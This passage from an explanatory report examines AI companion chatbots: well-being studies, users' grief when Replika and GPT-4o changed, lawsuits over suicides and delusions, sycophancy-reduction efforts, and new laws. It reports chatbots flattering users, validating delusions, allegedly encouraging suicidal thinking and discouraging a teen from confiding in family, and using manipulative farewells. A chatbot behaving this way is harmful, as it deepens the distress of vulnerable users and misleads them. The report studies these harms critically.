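| Own description of the relationship | −0.32* | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Share of donated chats | −0.27* | −0.13 | no estimate |

People who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being on every measure. The result for self-disclosure is much less certain. Among people whose main purpose was companionship, those who told their chatbots more about themselves had lower well-being, while greater disclosure went with very slightly higher well-being among everyone else. But fewer than 12 per cent of participants, about 130 people, chose companionship from the list of purposes. About half of participants used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship, and in that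 larger group the link between disclosure and well-being was small and could have been due to chance.

People's disclosures also suggest that distress often came first. In the most revealing conversations, Zhang and colleagues found emotional distress, suicidal thoughts and drug or alcohol use. Some people described problems that went back to childhood. People in serious trouble have more painful things to tell a chatbot, and they would have low well-being whether or not they confided in it.

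More intense use on its own was associated with higher well-being in the survey data, but not in the analysis of donated chats. The measure of intensity included time spent, emotional connection and how much chatbots were part of daily life, so it partly reflects how much people enjoyed using them.

Stanford's own account of the study, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), makes a stronger claim than the paper. It says that people with few offline ties "felt more lonely after" seeking emotional support from chatbots. But the researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not compare how anyone felt before and after.

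In the paper's figures, more intense use went with higher well-being, especially among people with few close friends and relatives, although the account also links intense use by people with smaller networks to poor well-being. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with about 0.36 points more well-being among people with few close ties (one standard deviation below average) and about 0.14 points more among people with many (one standard deviation above). People with few close ties had lower well-being overall, and companionship with a chatbot did not make up for it. Companionship was linked to lower well-being about as strongly among people with many close ties as among people with few.

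### A year later on Character.AI

The same team's follow-up, *Living with AI Companions*, tried to establish which came first. Of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 answered again about a year later, including 108 who had stopped using it. Intense use, companionship and self-disclosure in the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being in the second, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use.

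*Living with AI Companions* reports indirect links between early intense chatbot use and both lower well-being and less time with others in person a year later. People who used chatbots intensely at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who were intense users at that point had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. The researchers take this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. However, they asked about time in person only in the second survey, alongside well-being and current use. The same pattern would appear if unhappy people had withdrawn from their friends and then turned to a chatbot.

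The links were also tiny. Use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower, through time spent with other people. Even this estimate is uncertain, because intense users and happier people were both less likely to answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this but acknowledge that some bias may remain.

### Can a chatbot relieve loneliness and still increase it?

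Chatbots can relieve loneliness briefly and still increase it over time. The French trial seems to have found something close to this, since people enjoyed their conversations and ended up lonelier. Suppose a conversation each evening lowers a man's loneliness by 10 points out of 100 for an hour, but he goes out a little less because of it, which raises his loneliness by one point for the other 15 hours he is awake. He would be right to say that every conversation helps, but averaged over his waking hours, he is about a third of a point lonelier (15 minus 10, divided by 16).

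The figures are invented, and he would benefit overall if his social life suffered less. The result therefore depends on what the conversation replaces, since he loses more by missing time with a friend than by missing television alone. Chatbot use can also do harm without reducing contact with others. For example, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were slightly less satisfied with the time they spent with others.

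On this reasoning, people with almost nobody to talk to should have the most to gain from a chatbot, because they have less company to lose. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. That is encouraging, but people who join such a programme when they feel at their worst often feel better later anyway. A chatbot may also ease a person's loneliness enough that they stop looking for company.

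Headlines overstate the evidence that vulnerable people fare worse. Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 Replika users who scored worse on measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health with 47 who scored better. The vulnerable group did not report a greater effect on their relationships. With groups of that size, the trial could have missed a moderate difference, and it did not recruit people in crisis.

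Modest use probably has only small average effects in either direction. Guingrich and Graziano note that even the links with heavier use in the first version of the MIT–OpenAI paper were small. The 0.48-point difference between companionship users and others on Character.AI is larger, at about a third of a standard deviation or slightly more, but a good deal of it probably reflects unhappiness that people had before they used the chatbot.

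None of the trials assigned anyone to heavy use. People in the MIT–OpenAI trial averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28. Replika users had to chat for at least ten minutes a day, and the French participants had to have only one conversation a day. Someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours every night gives up far more time, so the harm could be much greater than in these trials, or no greater if that person would have had nobody to see in those hours.

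## What happens when a chatbot changes, or when heavy use ends in crisis?

When a company abruptly changes a chatbot, some of the people attached to it grieve much as they would for a person. Other heavy users have developed delusions or died by suicide, and plaintiffs in dozens of lawsuits blame the chatbot. The evidence that changes cause grief is fairly good, but nobody yet knows how often chatbots cause a crisis or how often they prevent one. Some users mourn the same affirming manner that plaintiffs in many of the lawsuits complain about.

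### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content on the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*), and companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject".

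Luka gave no warning, and users did not know why the feature had gone or whether it would return. Some took the new reply as rejection by a partner, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version. According to *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard Gazette article (Boles, 2026), Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app.

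### The end of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and, after protests, restored it within days for paying subscribers. In September the company began moving conversations on sensitive or emotional subjects to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

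OpenAI (2026) said it had improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But only people paying at least $20 a month could use the model. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it. To Vima, in a report republished from the Wall Street Journal, pointed out that 0.1 per cent of users could also be hundreds of thousands of people.

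According to the same report, people briefed on the decision said another reason was that OpenAI officials had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly described GPT-4o in October as a model that some users loved and that "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

OpenAI says in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the retired models remain available to outside developers, but this was little help to people who wanted the same companion back. Wu found that OpenAI withdrew the developers' copy of the later ChatGPT version on 17 February, and that the newest fixed version still available dates from November 2024.

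Grief was only one reason for the protests. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described relying on it, for example for creative work. Many writers also resented having no say in the decision. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters thought but not how many users agreed with them.

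### Measuring the grief

De Freitas and colleagues have since compared the two events in a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Boles reports that they collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post by its tone and main emotion, and noted any mention of loss or mental health.

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
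|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing the chatbot that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The change was larger among Replika users, who had chosen an app sold for close relationships and had no warning. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, people on both forums who saw the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old chatbot back.

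These figures are shares of posts rather than people, and upset people post more. In the 2024 paper, which covered only Replika, the number of posts rose from 93 a day to 374. That paper's daily averages imply a smaller rise in the share of negative posts, from about 25 to 38 per cent, so the result depends partly on how the researchers collected and sorted the posts. Posts containing words linked to poor mental health rose from 4 out of 3,072 to 63 out of 9,721. Their share grew fivefold but stayed below 1 per cent.

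The update nevertheless probably caused the change in mood. De Freitas and colleagues found no such rise in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. They also read 100 of the posts their software had classed as sad, and found that 65 mentioned sadness and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion.

The team also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. On a scale from 0 to 100, they expected to mourn a pet most (75), then Replika (64), and a favourite brand much less (47). They expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing a favourite car or app, which suggests mourning is more than strong disappointment. The team recruited participants through Replika's official forums with the help of its chief executive, so they were probably more devoted than most users.

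In an experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined that an update had either changed nothing or made their companion cold towards them. Half also read that they could go back to the old version.

| Imagined update | Mourning without a way back | Mourning with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 16 |
| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced mourning by about a quarter when the companion had turned cold. When nothing had changed, it slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect that something had. Technical improvements can also upset people. In another experiment, people who imagined that their companion had become more capable and could now love hundreds of other users at the same time scored 40, while those who imagined only better language skills scored 21. All of these people were predicting their feelings, which is less reliable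 than reporting them.

### Why a safer model can hurt the most attached users

A company can rarely remove what is dangerous in a chatbot's manner without also removing what is comforting. A model that readily affirms what people say may help a woman who has just left a violent husband, but it may also encourage a man's belief that his neighbours are spying on him. To protect him, the company usually has to change the model for her too. The more attached she is, the more she loses, even if the old model never put her at risk.

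Somebody who talks to a chatbot all night may be at greatest risk from its agreement and also have the fewest people to turn to when it changes. A company may still be right to retire a harmful model, because users' grief may pass, while the harm would have continued. But nobody has compared the grief with the harm, and letting users return to the old model would reduce their grief but also restore the risk.

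A new model can also seem colder even when an outsider would judge it no less sympathetic. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted conversations, each with ten user messages, on three OpenAI models. They repeated every conversation five times and scored each reply from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
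| Recognising a crisis | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.3 |

The models differed most at particular moments. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. The results suggest that newer models are better at detecting danger but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

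Keeman and Keeman used their own company's automated scoring, and GPT-5-mini is smaller than the main GPT-5. Equal scores for empathy also don't show that the protesters were wrong, because people can grieve the loss of a particular chatbot even when its replacement is just as empathetic.

Advance warning seems to be of limited help. Users of the companion app Soulmate had time to say goodbye before it closed, but the researcher Jaime Banks told Scientific American that they expressed "deep grief", even though they understood that the chatbot was not a real person. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no platform has yet designed a way to end users' relationships with chatbots. It predicts that more of these relationships will end suddenly as regulators demand protection for vulnerable users.

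### How a long conversation can reinforce a false belief

Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are sending him signals with their porch light. A chatbot trained on answers that people approve of may call this an interesting observation and ask what the signals mean. Once he explains, the model is continuing a text in which both sides treat the signals as real, so it is more likely to agree than it was at the start. If the product has memory, the idea may also carry over into later conversations, perhaps without any doubts the chatbot expressed.

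The man may meanwhile count each reply as fresh evidence. Suppose he starts by giving his idea a 1 per cent chance of being true, and assumes that the chatbot is one and a half times as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Ten agreeing replies would raise his estimate to about 37 per cent, and 20 would raise it to about 97 per cent. Agreement from 20 independent experts could justify that increase, but a chatbot that would have agreed anyway provides no evidence, and its later replies build on its earlier ones. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* argues that an agreeable chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational person into delusion.

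Suicidal thinking can deepen in a similar way. If someone writes that nothing will ever improve, a model that reflects feelings back may confirm the hopelessness it was meant to ease. A friend who heard the same thing for three hours would probably become alarmed and call somebody.

Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation grows. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its protections work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over long ones. A model might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer its training was meant to prevent. Ten-message tests like Keeman and Keeman's are too short to detect this.

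Each of these steps is plausible, and the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain many examples of a chatbot inflating a user's ideas. It is harder to establish where the process began, because mania can keep a person awake and writing all night. A very long conversation may therefore be a symptom of an illness as well as a cause.

### What a case report can establish

In a 2025 case report, Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a young woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed that the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but the psychosis returned three months later.

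The case shows that a chatbot can validate a delusion while it is developing, and the logs are better evidence of this than a patient's memory would be. The case does not show that she would have stayed well without the chatbot. She had been short of sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. A relapse after renewed exposure would normally strengthen the evidence for a suspected cause, but before her relapse she had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulants, while still using chatbots heavily.

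Case counts alone cannot give a rate of harm, because a rate also requires the number of people who used chatbots in the same way without harm. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to To Vima. Most people were using GPT-4o for well over a year, so one would expect it to dominate such a list whether or not it was unusually dangerous.

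The same problem applies to deaths. Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If 800 million ChatGPT users died by suicide at that rate, about 72,000 of them would die each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of those people would have talked to it about their troubles. A few dozen known cases therefore can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk. OpenAI's weekly figures on users in crisis, discussed earlier, don't show this either.

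### People whom chatbots helped

Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025. He also credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and make peace with his parents, and he cried when he learned that OpenAI was going to withdraw it. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

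Like the reports of harm, these accounts cannot show what would have happened without a chatbot. Estrella might have survived that night without one, and some of the people in the lawsuits might still have died. A death leads to an inquest and perhaps a lawsuit, whereas somebody who feels better after a bad night may never mention it. Surveys, however, miss people who died after a chatbot failed them. Only a comparison between similar people with and without a chatbot could show whether the benefit or the harm is larger.

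### The lawsuits

The first prominent case concerned Character.AI, a companion app. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that a character on the app had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. The company denied liability and argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had contributed to Setzer's death.

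The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. It said in a court filing that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

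More suits followed in California. Tech Justice Law Project and another group filed seven on 6 November 2025 for families of people who had died and for survivors of delusions, according to the Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025). In February 2026 a court brought 12 cases together before one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Raine* is one of them. Four of the cases allege a breach of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The order published in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also imposed a stay, which halted motions about evidence and further challenges to the complaints.

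The number of cases has kept growing, and some come from abroad. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge in July that the roughly two dozen suits then pending could become 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. A Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

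Police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate alleges ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related suit over the two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found that the suit did not overlap enough with the state proceedings to justify waiting, and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

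OpenAI has called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and says it continues to train ChatGPT to recognise and respond to distress. It adds that, with so many users, it will sometimes encounter people in serious trouble. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, says the company knew of the danger and acted too slowly. The coordinated cases have not yet settled the dispute, and on 1 December 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

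Some states have passed laws, and some have sued OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general filed suit on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make people dependent. The main charge may be easier to prove than a family's claim, because a state would have to show that OpenAI misled the public about the risks, whereas a family has to show that ChatGPT contributed to one particular death.

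## Which remedies have been tried, and do they work?

Companies have trained newer chatbots to flatter people less and to respond more carefully to signs of attachment, and their own tests suggest that this worked. But the tests score the chatbots' replies, so they do not show whether anybody became less dependent. Most other remedies, including the break reminders that several laws now require, have even less evidence behind them.

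### Retraining the model

The trials of warmth and sycophancy described earlier give some reason to expect that retraining would help a little, but none tested a change that a company had made to its own product.

OpenAI made such a change to GPT-5 in October 2025. It first wrote guides to good and bad replies for conversations that show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. OpenAI then trained the model to follow the guides. OpenAI reported three results for emotional reliance:

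| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in recent ChatGPT use | GPT-5 of August 2025 | about 80% fewer bad replies |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, graded by software | GPT-5 of August 2025 | acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97% |
| 507 replies rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer bad replies |

In the software-graded test, bad replies fell from 50 to 3 per cent, a drop of 94 per cent, far more than the clinicians found. The clinicians compared the new model with a different old one, which may explain part of the gap. The software also graded replies against the guides OpenAI had used in training, while the clinicians used their own judgement. Across all the mental-health topics, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

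One of OpenAI's sample replies answers a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to real people. It includes the line "you deserve connection with others too", which follows the guides. But it also offers to be there at any time and ends by asking why these conversations feel easier, so a user could agree with the reply and keep chatting.

Later versions have not clearly improved on this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a language model plays a difficult user over a long conversation and software checks every reply. On emotional reliance, 98.9 per cent of replies were acceptable in the June 2026 version of ChatGPT's main model and 96.1 per cent in the August version, which OpenAI does not treat as a significant difference. At the August rate, a conversation with 50 replies would contain about two bad ones, though ordinary users should see fewer because OpenAI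 chooses hard cases for the test. The self-harm score fell significantly, from 96.7 to 90.1 per cent, although OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users.

Anthropic has concentrated on reducing sycophancy. In December 2025, it reported that its three newest models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower for sycophancy than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 in long conversations with a simulated user. It also had the new models continue real conversations begun by older versions of Claude, as if they had written the earlier replies themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10 per cent of these, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Anthropic had not selected conversations in which the older model had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. It also sees a trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to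 push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of conversations seeking guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The rate was also higher when people argued with Claude, at 18 per cent, compared with 9 per cent when they did not. Anthropic therefore trained its next models on invented relationship problems in which the user criticises Claude's first answer or gives it a lot of one-sided detail.

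In a test that continued conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop came from the new training, because much else changed between versions. Claude models also did the grading in both the training and the test, and staff checked only a small subset, so Anthropic could have missed a fault that the graders shared.

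### Changing the product around the model

In 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions, but its announcement gives no figures on whether people then stopped or came back less often. California has since made reminders compulsory for some users after three hours. The MIT Media Lab's survey suggests that few sessions on companion apps last even one hour. A boy who talks to a chatbot for 50 minutes four times a day spends over three hours with it but might never see a reminder.

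There is more research on memory, though little of it involves users. Bensal and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, showed that a model is much less likely to adopt a user's mistake when its notes keep both sides of the conversation. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) drew on interviews with 14 users of AI companions and characters to study when a companion should mention the past at all. One user was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. But she had liked it when the companion used the same kind of memory to ask whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried.

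Guo and colleagues used the interviews to write a set of instructions called Reconsider. Before using a stored detail, the model checks whether it is still true, whether the user would permit its use, whether it adds anything, whether there is a reason to use it now, and how much of it to use. The model then ignores the detail, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first.

The team compared 400 pairs of replies from five models, with one reply in each pair written using these instructions and the other without them. Two language models, rather than users, judged the replies. Reconsider won more often than it lost, by 15 per cent of all pairs for one judge and 23 per cent for the other. The advantage was not reliable for the GPT and Claude models, and the judges' scores depended partly on which company's model had written the reply. One interviewee said that good recall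 made a character feel like a real person, so better-timed memories might also strengthen attachment.

Age checks range from asking users to declare their age to guessing it from how they write. Anthropic requires Claude's users to confirm that they are 18 or over, and closes accounts it finds belong to minors. OpenAI allows teenagers but applies stricter rules to anyone it believes is under 18. It trains its model not to engage in romantic role-play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. In its test of difficult teenage conversations about emotional reliance, 92.1 per cent of the August 2026 model's replies were acceptable, about the same as before.

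OpenAI announced parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and said in a later update that parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown in these announcements that age checks or parental controls reduce dependence.

Companies also direct people in crisis to human help. On Claude, a small model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and displays a banner listing helplines from a network covering more than 170 countries. Learning whether anyone called a helpline is much harder than counting how often the banner appears. If OpenAI's defence in the *Raine* lawsuit is accurate, even repeated advice to seek help is not always enough.

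### Limits that users set themselves

Some users try remedies of their own. One person interviewed by Guo and colleagues turned off the companion's unprompted messages, and another opened a new conversation to keep an old problem out of it. Among the people Vecchione and colleagues followed, some set limits or stopped altogether. But people who noticed that a practical habit had become an emotional one rarely stopped, partly because they had nobody else to talk to. One said, "I do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't."

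Accounts of cutting down differ depending on where researchers find them. Some Reddit users in Shen and colleagues' study described relapse and withdrawal, whereas one of Eom and Renner's interviewees simply deleted the chatbot. People who stop easily have little reason to post in a forum about addiction. None of these studies set limits for some users and not others, so they cannot show whether setting a limit works.

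Namvarpour and colleagues think companies should make leaving easier, with memory that users control, conversation histories they can take elsewhere, and emotional as well as technical support. The researchers have not tested these proposals.

### Does California's law cover ChatGPT?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people interact with in ordinary language, that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and that is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", including by showing humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

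When a woman of thirty asks ChatGPT to be her boyfriend, it converses with her in ordinary language and adapts its answers to her, which meets the first part of the definition. It can also greet her affectionately each morning and, with memory on, refer to what she said the day before. The definition depends on what the system is capable of, so OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a tool does not exclude it. If she turned memory off, OpenAI might argue that her conversations no longer formed one relationship, but the product would still be capable of sustaining one.

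The law excludes some video-game characters and voice-controlled speakers, as well as bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. ChatGPT serves many of these purposes, but OpenAI also advertises it for personal use, which makes the last exclusion hard to rely on. ChatGPT is therefore probably a companion chatbot under California law. Lawyers at Bass, Berry & Sims likewise conclude that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it counts as one unless an exclusion applies.

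The law gives the woman very little protection. OpenAI must tell her that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled, and she already knows that ChatGPT is artificial. The company must also have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring people to crisis services, and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If she were fifteen and OpenAI knew it, the company would also have to remind her at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. The law does not address emotional dependence in adults or require companies to measure it. The annual reports due from July 2027 cover only crisis referrals and procedures for suicidal thinking, so they will not show whether the break reminders work.

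### New York, China and newer laws

New York's first law on companions, enacted in May 2025, is narrower. According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), it covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking emotional questions unprompted and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

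Replika fits this definition easily. ChatGPT is a harder case, because OpenAI could argue that it does not design the assistant to simulate a relationship or ask emotional questions unprompted. New York's test depends mainly on how the maker designs and markets a product, while California's depends on what the product can do.

China's measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists question-answering, work assistants and education among the services the measures exclude, provided these involve no ongoing emotional interaction. An assistant that many people use for comfort does not fit clearly into either group. The measures require a safety assessment before its maker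 adds a companion feature, but it is less clear how they apply when users turn an ordinary assistant into a companion without such a feature. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures need clearer definitions.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, 2025 law | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reminders | Known minors, every three hours | All users, at the start and every three hours | Users who show signs of dependence, every two hours |
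| Rule against encouraging dependence | No | No | Yes |
| Penalties | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or closure |
| General-purpose assistant used as a companion | Probably covered | Doubtful | Unclear |

China's measures go furthest. They forbid companies to pander excessively to users or damage users' real relationships, and they ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. If a user seems at risk of suicide, the company must contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies must also let users leave promptly when they ask, which would rule out the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. A company must give notice when it shuts down a service, but this rule does not clearly cover replacing the model while keeping the service running, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

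In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and limit harm to children and teenagers. The inquiry covered makers of both general-purpose assistants and companion apps. Such an inquiry gathers information and does not itself require companies to change their products.

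Most of the newer American laws concern minors. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 New York's governor signed one that bans companies from offering under-18s features such as chatbots that pretend to be human or build emotional dependency, with penalties of up to $25,000. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some news reports describe it as covering chatbots and others as covering companion chatbots, so its effect on general-purpose assistants is uncertain.

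Xinhua reports that California passed a law in September requiring chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of risks to children and submit to independent audits. The law applies to chatbot developers in general, so it should also cover makers of assistants. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's new laws also limit chatbot sessions.

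Oregon and Washington passed companion-chatbot laws in March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's law requires companies to disclose that users are talking to AI, interrupt conversations about suicide with a referral to crisis services, and file annual reports, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). IAPP reports that Washington's law forbids keeping minors engaged by imitating a romance or by presenting purchases as necessary to continue the relationship. Washington's definition of a companion chatbot resembles California's, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), so it probably also covers some general-purpose assistants.

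### Objections to intervening

Many adults with AI partners say that they, not a company or a government, should decide how close they get to a chatbot. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the early American laws with a draft of China's measures and finds that the American laws largely leave that decision to users, stepping in for extreme dangers such as suicide. China's approach treats users as vulnerable and companies as responsible for the values they build into their chatbots.

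One argument for intervening is that people may not see the harm at the time. The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, people at first rated conversations positively even when their ability to make decisions suffered. That is a good reason to distrust users' ratings as a measure of safety, but a weaker reason to forbid the conversations, since adults make many choices they later regret. The form of intervention also matters. A company has to give its chatbot some default manner, so making it less flattering restricts users less than banning romantic role-play.

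Intervention can also remove support that people have no way to replace. Vecchione and colleagues cite surveys in which 60 per cent of American therapists were taking no new patients in 2022, and the average wait for behavioural health care in 2025 was 48 days. People whose chatbot refuses to discuss their distress still face that wait. But a chatbot can be made less sycophantic and still let people talk about their distress. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, making a chatbot warmer did not detectably improve mental health, though that may not hold for people who have no one else to talk to.

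Protecting users also requires monitoring them. To notice a crisis that develops over several conversations, ChatGPT now carries short safety summaries from one to the next. In OpenAI's tests, this improved safe replies by 39 per cent in cases involving suicide and self-harm. But the summaries also keep a record of somebody's worst moments. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to catch enough real cases. A false alarm does little harm if it displays a helpline, but it could do real damage if it leads a company to ring a person's mother.

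Age checks have a similar drawback, because a company has to collect information from adults to identify children. New York's new law tries to limit this by requiring companies to delete age data after the check and to offer a way to prove age without government identification, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California's 2025 law avoids the problem by protecting only users the company knows are minors, but this gives companies a reason not to find out which users are minors.

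Reminders that a chatbot is not human may not help, since most people who grow attached to one already know this. For someone with no friends, advice to talk to other people could feel like a rejection, much as Replika users felt rejected when their companions began changing the subject. Gentler wording might avoid this. OpenAI's sample reply, for example, thanks the user before mentioning other people. But OpenAI scored such replies on whether they followed its guides, and did not report whether users who received them called a friend, closed the app or felt more alone.
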